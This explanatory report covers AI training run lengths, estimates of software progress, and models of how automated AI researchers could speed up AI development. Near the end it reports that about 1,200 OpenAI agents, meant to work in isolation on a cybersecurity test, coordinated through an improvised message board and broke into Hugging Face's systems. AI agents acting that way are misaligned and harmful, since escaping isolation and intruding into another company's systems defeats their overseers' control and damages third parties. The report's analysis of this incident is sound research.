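*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which a student wrote in 2023 with an Epoch AI mentor, compared theoretical limits on the length of training runs with 95 past runs. The longest had lasted six months, which ruled out only the lowest limit then in use, 5.4 months. That limit assumed that hardware, software and budgets all grew and that nobody could add chips.

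Developers' hardware choices fitted the theory badly. On average, they used GPUs that were 2.54 years out of date, which gave about half the compute per dollar of the best available chips. Longer runs used worse hardware than shorter ones in only one year, which had just four runs, though this pattern should be common if developers were trading time against newer chips. Members of the research group EleutherAI told the student that progress in hardware and software is too unpredictable to plan around. They also said that OpenAI had changed GPT-4's hardware partway through training, which lengthened the run.

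This is good evidence that developers did not choose run lengths by calculating 1/g, but weaker evidence against the limit itself. Hardware contributes only 0.30 of the combined rate of 1.40. Without it, the best length would still be 1/1.10 years, or about 10.9 months, because a developer who never buys the latest chips still loses by keeping an old training method too long.

The post also found that longer runs got more compute per dollar, and took this as a sign that developers could have gained by training for longer. This finding is consistent with the theory, which sets an upper limit of 3.6 years on run length when only hardware improves. All the runs were far shorter than that, and the theory implies that below the limit, longer runs get more compute per dollar.

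Most runs in the sample were also unlike those the theory is about. Universities and small companies often train on chips they already have, while frontier developers buy new clusters for training. The post checked its results on larger runs, but it counted any run above 10²⁰ FLOP as large, and the largest run known to Epoch AI in 2024 used about 500,000 times that much compute.

Old chips can also be the better choice because new hardware can be unreliable, which compute per dollar does not measure. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, recalls supporting a very large run at Microsoft on GPUs that were among the first off the production line. The new hardware failed in ways that nobody had documented, so specialists had to watch the run around the clock. Sirovatka and colleagues also had recurring faults on their new B300 GPUs, which updated firmware gradually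 reduced.

A more serious problem is that the theory attributes the whole price of the chips to one run, although the owner can use them afterwards to train the next model or serve customers. A short run on many chips is therefore cheaper than the theory assumes. If developers could rent any number of chips for any length of time, they would do best to wait until just before the deadline and then train on an enormous cluster. The critical batch size and the communication delays between chips would then determine the length of the run.

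These considerations favour shorter runs, so 1/g can still serve as a rough upper limit. An Epoch AI researcher defended it as such in a comment on the post. He thought developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but he still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

### Runs in 2025 and 2026

Few published figures show whether frontier runs have reached seven months. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, developers no longer disclose training duration for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Of these, 34 concerned data, compute and other inputs, including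 the time needed to build the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of those 34 points.

Smaller developers publish more, but their runs are weak evidence of how long frontier runs last. SK Telecom's run lasted 73 days, well short of seven months, and used about a tenth as many GPUs as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Lockwood, who works for the data infrastructure company VAST, thinks typical runs are now much shorter. He had data on a couple of dozen production runs, and most developers in this sample seemed to train moderately sized models for hours or days rather than weeks or months. He gives two practical reasons: staff find it exhausting to watch a run day and night for months, and a run that goes irrecoverably wrong wastes less if it fails after a few hours.

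His sample does not contradict Epoch AI's trend, which covers only the largest models. He doesn't name the developers or list the individual run lengths, but his remark about moderately sized models suggests that few of the runs were at the frontier. Large data centres can also do many such runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month, based on its total compute.

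Lockwood also claims that a run lasting a month on 10,000 GPUs would take three days on 100,000. That is close to true if the original batch was far below the critical size. If it was at the critical size, the trade-off formula of McCandlish and colleagues implies that a batch ten times as large needs 55% as many updates. If each update took as long as before, the run would last more than 16 days.

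### New models from old weights

The length of the latest run can also understate how long a model took to train. Developers often continue training from existing weights, for example by using reinforcement learning to teach an older model to reason. When Epoch AI estimated how much training time and chips each contributed to compute growth, it excluded models fine-tuned from earlier ones because it wanted to measure pretraining.

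Suppose a developer pretrains a model for five months and releases it. The developer then releases a second model after training the first for two more months with reinforcement learning, and a third after training the second for another two months. The third model's weights have gone through nine months of training in sequence, although no single run lasted more than five months.

A developer that reuses a model's weights can apply new reinforcement-learning methods without waiting for another pretraining run. Improvements to pretraining or to the network's design mostly have to wait until the developer trains a new model from scratch. Frontier training runs could therefore stop getting longer, or even get shorter, while the combined length of the successive runs behind each new model kept growing.

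## Measurements of software progress and its effect on training time

Epoch AI's estimate that a training run should last about 8.6 months assumes that software makes training 3 times as efficient each year. Other estimates of this yearly gain range from about 1.6 times to 60 times, largely because researchers count different things.

Researchers measure software progress by picking a score and comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach it at two dates. If one model reached it with 10²⁴ operations and another reached it two years later with 10²³, software improved tenfold in two years, or by a factor of about 3.2 per year.

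### What the estimates count

The figure of 3 times a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.8, each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. A study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) found a similar halving time of 9 months for image recognition.

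The 2024 study covers only pretraining, and it assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. That assumption is false, and Epoch AI accepts a critic's argument that the error could be large in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used broader tests. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they looked at families of models that share the same methods and data, and measured k, the rise in capability for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The yearly saving follows from

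yearly fall in compute needed = e^(yearly rise in capability at fixed compute / k)

With a yearly rise of 0.297 and a k of 0.168, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. The range is wide, from 1 to 50 times a year, mainly because k is estimated from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly fall, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives a fall of about 20 times.

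The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. The usual method is to find the model that reached the score with the least training compute at each date, then fit a line through these models. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 16 a year as a median over different scores, and about 60 as a weighted average. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, uses 60 as the top of its range.

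Catch-up is fast partly because later developers can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. The measured training compute leaves out what was used to train the larger model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Newer models may also reach a score by reasoning at length, which uses more compute at inference but not in training. And because each trend line passes through only a few models, one unusual model can make it much steeper; one line implied progress of 30,000 times a year.

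Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, got very different estimates of software progress from a single dataset of 809 models. Improvements shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 per year. But the compute used to train the smallest model to reach one low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. These catch-up rates help to predict how soon others can copy a frontier model, but they are a poor guide to how much a developer's next frontier run will gain from better software.

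Controlled experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public training recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han name several gains that their tests would miss, including those that appear only in larger models or with longer texts.

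None of these estimates fully covers reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress across all training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public data and recipes, small models | 1.57 times | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text | 3 times | 8.6 months |
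| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6 times | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10 times | 4.6 months |

The last column uses the 1/g formula to calculate the longest sensible run, assuming hardware improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. If software improves by more than a factor of 3 a year, developers have a reason to stop lengthening their runs sooner than Epoch AI predicted.

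### Fewer operations, fewer steps and more work at once

Software can shorten a training run by reducing the number of operations, reducing the number of updates that must happen in order, or letting chips do more of the work at the same time. The estimates above count only operations. FlashAttention, for example, computes part of a transformer with less data movement. As Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, so the improvement does not show up in a count of operations.

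The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, measures training time directly. Entrants train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on fixed hardware, and they can reduce the number of updates or the time each one takes. In 2024, entrants made the run about 9% faster by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that carries out the training, because the same updates each took less time. A better optimiser reaches the target loss in fewer updates. If it halved the number of updates but made each one take 20% longer, the run would be about 1.7 times as fast. Records have come at very uneven intervals, and such a small model hardly tests communication between large numbers of chips.

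Over longer periods, the savings in time are much larger. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat program matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight H100s. The time fell 56-fold and the cost fell almost 600-fold, from about $43,000 to $73, partly because the chips were better.

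A developer can use an efficiency gain to finish training sooner, train a stronger model or run more copies. Take the cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days and can then run 116,000 copies of it. Suppose new software reaches the same capability with a tenth of the operations, and the saving comes equally from a smaller model and less data. The model and the dataset then each shrink by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

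If the developer wants to finish sooner, it can train an equally capable model in nine days, provided its chips stay as busy as before. The new run needs only about 1.8 times fewer sequential updates, because by the law of Zhang and colleagues the critical batch size also falls when there is less data. Each update therefore has to be about 5.4 times as fast. This is feasible when an update takes tens of seconds, as SK Telecom's did. If signal delays already limit the speed of updates, the tenfold gain would shorten the run only about 1.8 times, plus any time saved by using fewer layers.

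To get a stronger model, the developer can keep the original model size, data and 90-day training time. The result should match what the old software could do with ten times the compute, in a run that would have needed about 1.8 times as many updates. The developer can therefore get the stronger model in fewer serial steps with better software than with extra chips.

The smaller model also uses 3.2 times less compute per token, so the cluster can run about 370,000 copies at the original speed. A developer that chooses the nine-day run also gets these extra copies. The number of copies would rise tenfold only if the whole saving came from making the model smaller.

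### Transformers and recurrent networks

Software also determines how much of each update can run in parallel. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a summary called the hidden state. Each new state depends on the previous state and the next token:

new state = f(previous state, next token)

A recurrent network must take 4,096 steps in order to process a text of 4,096 tokens, because each step depends on the one before. A transformer uses attention, which compares the tokens with one another directly, so in training the chips can process the whole text at once. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a key reason why transformers spread so quickly. Measurements of the compute that transformers saved do not include the advantage of processing tokens in parallel.

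Some recurrent networks can be trained in parallel too. If f is linear, two steps combine into one. Suppose the states follow h₁ = a₁h₀ + b₁ and h₂ = a₂h₁ + b₂. Substituting the first into the second gives

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This has the same form as a single step, and the chips can compute both brackets before they have h₀. They can therefore combine steps in pairs, as they would when adding a long list of numbers, and cover all 4,096 steps in 12 rounds. Mamba and other state space models work this way, but being linear limits what they can compute.

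Danieli and colleagues at Apple extended the approach to nonlinear networks. Their program guesses all 4,096 states at once, then corrects the guesses together using Newton's method. Each correction treats the network as if it were linear near the current guess, so it can use the same pairwise combination. Three corrections were enough for the networks they tested, which reduces the 4,096 steps to about 36 rounds of combination. They report speed-ups of up to 665 times over plain step-by-step processing. They also trained recurrent models with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

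The method saves time by doing more arithmetic. Combining two steps means multiplying matrices, and with an ordinary recurrent network the amount of arithmetic grows with the cube of the size of the hidden state. Danieli and colleagues therefore simplified their networks so that most entries in these matrices are zero. The method is guaranteed to reach the right answer only after as many corrections as there are tokens, and making that many would be slower than working step by step. A network performing an inherently serial computation, in the sense used by Liu and colleagues, would probably need many corrections. Even with this method, the training updates have to run in series, and the finished model still writes one token at a time.

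### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Estimates of software progress usually assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. If it saves more in large runs, growth in compute can look like software progress. Suppose a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of two at one scale, and that factor doubles each time the run becomes ten times larger. A developer that adopts the method and then scales up tenfold a year will seem to double its efficiency every year without changing the software again.

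Gundlach, Fogelson and other colleagues looked for such effects by training small transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before transformers. At the smallest scale they compared, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. Including published estimates for better data, mixtures of experts and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the small-scale gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

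Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. Following the Chinchilla rule instead of Kaplan and colleagues' advice reduces it another 3.7-fold, and all other changes reduce it 2.6-fold. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms.

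The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. As developers scale up mixture-of-experts transformers, the models seem to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. But Gundlach and colleagues treat them as a constant two times more efficient than transformers without experts, so they show no progress against that baseline.

Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but not conclusive. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 come from extending the curves by about five orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope, or an LSTM with better settings, could change those figures a lot. Epoch AI also points out that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

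Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the most valuable algorithmic improvements take a lot of compute even to discover. He and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, whereas he credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. If researchers can recognise such improvements only in large runs, a shortage of compute also slows software progress.

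Josephson's main example of progress with limited hardware is DeepSeek-V3. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B, though the two models differ in training data as well as design. DeepSeek used a mixture-of-experts design, lower-precision arithmetic and a form of attention that needs less memory. Josephson says the most important of its methods work best at scale. The example shows that software can advance a long way without a larger run, but it is weaker evidence that DeepSeek needed large runs to find these methods.

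Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that software progress had not slowed even though few developers could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many effects of scale. This weakens his case, because it implies that developers can find such improvements with experiments much smaller than their largest runs. Josephson's classification also relies mostly on published work and tests at a single model size, so it doesn't show how large an experiment has to be.

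Improving data may depend less on frontier-scale experiments, because researchers can compare datasets by training many small models. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than recipes at small scale, but they suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which can learn from a bigger and messier collection. They also think new recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible, by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

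### If the largest run stopped growing

If the size of the largest run were limited, developers would still get some of the gains that depend on scale. They would immediately get whatever a new, better architecture saves at the size they can already train, and would lose only the further savings from scaling it up.

Estimates of how fast software would then advance vary with the measurements used. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with training compute held fixed, compared with 0.55 at the frontier. Over three years, that is between one and two jumps as large as that from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, instead of three. The calculation assumes that software gains do not depend on scale, so the estimate for software may include some of the benefit of larger runs.

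The experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57 times a year already applies to a fixed amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues' figures are similar without the transformer. The other changes together reduced the compute needed by less than tenfold from 2017 to 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year, although this excludes gains from better data.

Over three years, software progress of 1.57 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 4, 3 times a year by 27, and 6 times a year by 216. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts recent growth in the training compute of the largest models at about 5 times a year, which would multiply each of these figures by 125. Mertens and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of frontier models' performance came from their large training compute, and expect frontier progress to slow significantly if compute grows more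 slowly. Their data end in March 2025, before most of today's reasoning models were released.

Reinforcement learning could make up for some of the loss. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost more to run. Better data could also help, but developers can't keep improving a fixed stock of text by filtering it, and the public datasets that Patel and Han tested are mostly different selections from the same crawl of the web.

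Software progress would therefore probably continue at between 1.5 and 6 times a year in pretraining, with a further, poorly measured contribution from reinforcement learning. The upper half of that range is less likely if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale. The rate also depends heavily on why the largest run stopped growing. If chips were scarce, developers would also have fewer large experiments. If chips were plentiful but a single run could not use more of them, developers could test many new methods in parallel at the largest size that still worked, which would make it easier to find improvements that appear only at that size.

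## Estimates of what more and faster AI researchers would add

Even with plenty of chips, an AI developer needs researchers to choose experiments and interpret the results. AI systems now do some of this work. If they come to do all of it, a developer could have a research staff far larger than any human one, and its members could think much faster than people do.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, 10¹³ tokens would cover the daily work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200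 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's models.

### More researchers and faster researchers

A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast finishes any chain of reasoning in a fiftieth of the time. Fifty researchers at normal speed can match this only if they can divide the work perfectly. In practice, they spend time coordinating, wait for one another's results and sometimes make the same discovery twice. The shortfall is the parallelisation penalty. Economists often describe it with an exponent, λ, so that N workers count as N^λ:

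research labour = speed of each worker × N^λ

If λ is 1, there is no penalty, and if it is 0, extra workers add nothing. With λ = 0.4, having 50 times as many workers adds about as much as making the original staff 4.8 times as fast (50^0.4). With λ = 0.7, it adds about as much as making them 15 times as fast.

The exponent λ also affects whether a developer with a fixed number of chips should run more copies of a model or faster ones. Anthropic's fast mode of February 2026 ran a model at 2.5 times the speed, but its price implied that the same chips could run only a fifteenth as many copies. With λ = 0.4, the loss of copies cuts research labour to about 34% of its former level and the extra speed raises it to 85%, so the developer would do better to keep the slower copies. With λ = 0.3, fast mode provides 11% more research labour than the slower copies. The two options are equal when λ is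 about 0.34, and a lower price for fast mode would raise that threshold.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future frontier developer. The other two have the same total compute but very different amounts of labour and time.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
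|---|---|---|---|
| Serial time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Usual mix at a frontier company | All world-class |
| Number of H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a real company with 10 million H100s and 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. Running each researcher takes about ten H100s, so together they use a fifth of the company's chips, leaving the rest for experiments and training.

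Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match the progress SlowCorp makes in its week. If so, AutomatedCorp should improve its algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times. He thinks a speed-up of more than 20 times would very probably bring at least three years' worth of overall AI progress within a year. Overall progress would speed up less than algorithmic progress because it also depends on chips and data, and because each further improvement is harder to find.

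He gives SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff but AutomatedCorp 50 times as many, because coordination gets harder as a company grows. He uses a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. The two changes then have effects of about the same size, because 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2.

With these exponents, AutomatedCorp has 50 × 3.2, or about 160, times NormalCorp's research labour, before counting the higher quality of its staff. A 20-fold speed-up is therefore already much smaller than the increase in labour. It implies that progress rises with labour to the power of about 0.6, presumably because the extra researchers share the same compute.

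Some readers thought a factor of 10 was more likely than a factor of 20, since a thousand research groups might all find the same few insights. Greenblatt replied that even λ = 0.4, about the harshest penalty for parallel work he had heard of, would only reduce the benefit of 50 times the workers to about fivefold, and would not affect the 50-fold gain in speed.

If AutomatedCorp really had 50 years, it could spend five of them on a single training run with 50,000 H100s. The company it represents would have to do the same computation in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million H100s, which is possible only if the run can spread over that many chips. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore any benefit AutomatedCorp gets from long runs, and any trouble SlowCorp would have in finishing its runs within a week.

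This helps the comparison isolate the effect of labour, but it leaves out the serial time that training takes. A 73-day run like SK Telecom's would take up ten years of working time for researchers who think 50 times as fast.

### Whether gaining labour mirrors losing it

The argument works only if adding labour speeds up progress about as much as removing it slows progress down. Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of it, saying that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today or if they worked a tenth as fast. But having fewer researchers is not equivalent to having slower ones. With λ = 0.4, a tenfold cut in numbers reduces research labour only 2.5-fold.

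Greenblatt discusses several reasons the symmetry might fail. People need time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so a single week yields less than a fiftieth of a year's progress. He accepts that this probably hurts SlowCorp more than the longer period helps AutomatedCorp, and suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The best few researchers may also account for much of a company's progress. SlowCorp loses all of them, while AutomatedCorp gets more researchers of a kind NormalCorp already has.

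A deeper objection is that companies have already balanced their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water on the same land would lose most of the crop, but a hundred times as much would add little. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. The compute available to researchers grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, without reaching a point where more stopped helping. Companies also cannot hire researchers who work much faster, at any price, so today's level of labour may be far below the ideal.

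But compute grew gradually, and researchers adapted their methods to it. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 H100s per employee, compared with NormalCorp's 2,500, and nobody knows how to use so many. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's ratio of chips to people, researchers would have automated their experiments much earlier and designed frontier runs to finish in a day. SlowCorp would then do much better than it first seems, and the symmetrical argument would predict a smaller gain for AutomatedCorp.

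In his most general reply, Greenblatt imagines aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly, and whose best researchers are no better than our median ones. They could argue that faster, better researchers would hardly help them, but our own progress suggests they would be wrong. He says we should expect a similar gain from a similar step beyond our own level, unless we have specific evidence that returns to labour fall sharply there.

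Waiting for computers may be such evidence. The aliens' training runs would take as many calendar days as ours, so during a 73-day run they would do only as much thinking as we do in about a day and a half. Faster researchers spend a larger share of their working lives waiting. Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. The table assumes that some share of a project's time today is spent waiting for computations that nobody can shorten.

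| Share of time spent waiting today | Slowdown if people thought 50 times more slowly | Speed-up if they thought 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times | 34 times |
| 10% | 45 times | 8.5 times |
| 50% | 26 times | 2 times |

The symmetry therefore no longer holds once serial compute is included, even when waiting takes up only a tenth of the time. These speed-ups are probably too low, because very fast researchers would choose shorter experiments and think more between them. The extent to which they could do this depends on how much they could learn about large runs from small, quick ones.

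### The dispute over AI 2027

Greenblatt's figures for the number and speed of AI researchers are close to those in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its forecasts, AI research runs 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 times with a system with general superintelligence.

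A critic argued that these multipliers ignore Amdahl's law. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but no better at the other ten, those ten still make up at least 1% of the work. Progress can then be at most 100 times as fast.

Greenblatt replied that the critic had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at all the activities involved, so none of them would still run at human speed and slow it down. He accepted that the law applies to a superhuman coder, which automates only part of the work. The critic largely conceded the point, but doubted that AI would become good at so many activities as soon as the scenario assumes, which is a disagreement about when the milestone arrives and not about the multiplier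 at that milestone.

The definition doesn't remove waiting for computation, because a training run takes as long for a superhuman researcher as for an ordinary one. Greenblatt agreed that compute could matter a great deal. He contrasted AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running 1,000 times as fast, would face no such limit. For AI research, he thought that choosing and running experiments better could make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He extrapolated from the gap between people. If the median employee at an AI company uses compute a tenth as well as the best one, then an AI two such tenfold gaps above the best employee would use it 100 times as well as that employee. The median-to-best ratio is a guess, and he has no data showing that the trend continues beyond the human range.

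*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has a formula for the limit that remaining human tasks impose, even if compute for AI researchers is unlimited:

greatest research capacity = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the amount of human labour and α is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for too little on another. When σ is 0, tasks cannot replace one another and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit. Automating 99% of tasks then raises capacity at most 100-fold, compared with at most 10,000-fold when σ is 0.5.

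Running AI more cheaply moves a company closer to this ceiling, but raising the ceiling requires AI that can do more of the tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson and three economists model progress in several fields that feed into one another. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome such bottlenecks. They add that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would limit progress.

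### Whether the speed-up would grow

A single increase in speed differs from a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues use a common growth model to ask when this would happen. A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour:

rate of change of A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. After full automation, better software allows more or better AI researchers. Under the model's assumption that E rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

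Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues use the averages λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 to calculate that progress becomes ten times as fast after software quality has doubled about 8.5 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching that speed takes about 17 months.

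A λ of 1.40 implies the opposite of a parallelisation penalty, since ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. If λ were 0.4 and r stayed the same, the growth rate would rise much more slowly with each doubling of software quality. Quality would have to double about 30 times, a billionfold improvement, before progress was ten times as fast. If the first doubling took the same time in both cases, reaching that point would take about four and a half years, and software might reach its physical limits first. The forecast of 17 months therefore depends on λ as well as r.

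The historical values of r could also be too high. Compute grew quickly over the period, so some apparent returns to labour may have come from larger experiments or from methods, such as the transformer, that save more compute in larger runs. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so r could also be higher than they suggest.

### Trammell's limit on useful researchers

The term E^λ has no upper limit. With λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of research by 32%, even if there are already a billion of them. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding,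 installing and testing improvements.

The article summarises his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which adds another quantity to the standard model. Parallelisation technology is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide research, do the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. Research then proceeds according to the scarcer input:

effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelisation technology)

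Suppose a company can make use of at most 20,000 researchers with existing tools. If it goes from 4,000 researchers to 200,000, it gets only as much from them as it would from 20,000. With λ = 0.4, research becomes 1.9 times as fast, compared with 4.8 times without the limit. The company could still speed up research by making each researcher more capable.

The effect of automation depends on how quickly this limit rises. If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research input, the limit makes no difference and the standard models hold. If it improves faster than the technological frontier but more slowly than research input, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

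Trammell expects the limit to come partly from the serial steps within each experiment and partly from coordination. Only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten the serial steps. Coordination is hard because a million researchers need a million useful things to do and have to learn from one another's results. AI researchers could be much better at this than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. That could raise the limit a great deal in one jump. But copies of one model also share its blind spots, so they are more likely to pursue the same ideas. Trammell thinks further training could eventually correct this.

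He does not claim that these limits will prevent an intelligence explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to organise them, but that this could change if the number of researchers grows extremely fast. Davidson has criticised the model. A forum commenter who recommended Trammell's work thought Davidson's objections were sound against using the model to predict when advanced AI will arrive, but not against using it to predict how quickly progress would accelerate afterwards.

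Nobody has measured how many AI agents can work on AI research in parallel before additional agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit. Every group would need the same amount of time and the same starting point. Otherwise, some groups would be looking for later improvements, which are harder to find, and their agents would seem less useful than they are.

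His paper also proposes studying the speedrun's past records. If most improvements work just as well without the others, many agents could have found them at the same time. If an improvement helps only once others are in place, people probably had to discover those others first.

The team experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that the limit depends on the task, but their teams were small and shared one agent's budget. A much larger group formed unplanned in 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Large groups of agents can evidently organise themselves to some extent, but the incident does not show how much more 1,200 agents achieved than a few dozen would have.

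### Replacing experiments with labour

AI researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for thinking. If chips stay fixed while research labour grows, progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Economists often represent this with

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and the halves mean that both inputs matter equally at the start. If labour grows 100-fold and compute stays the same, output grows about 30-fold with σ = 2, and the increase approaches tenfold as σ approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, output does not quite double, and adding more labour could never make it more than double.

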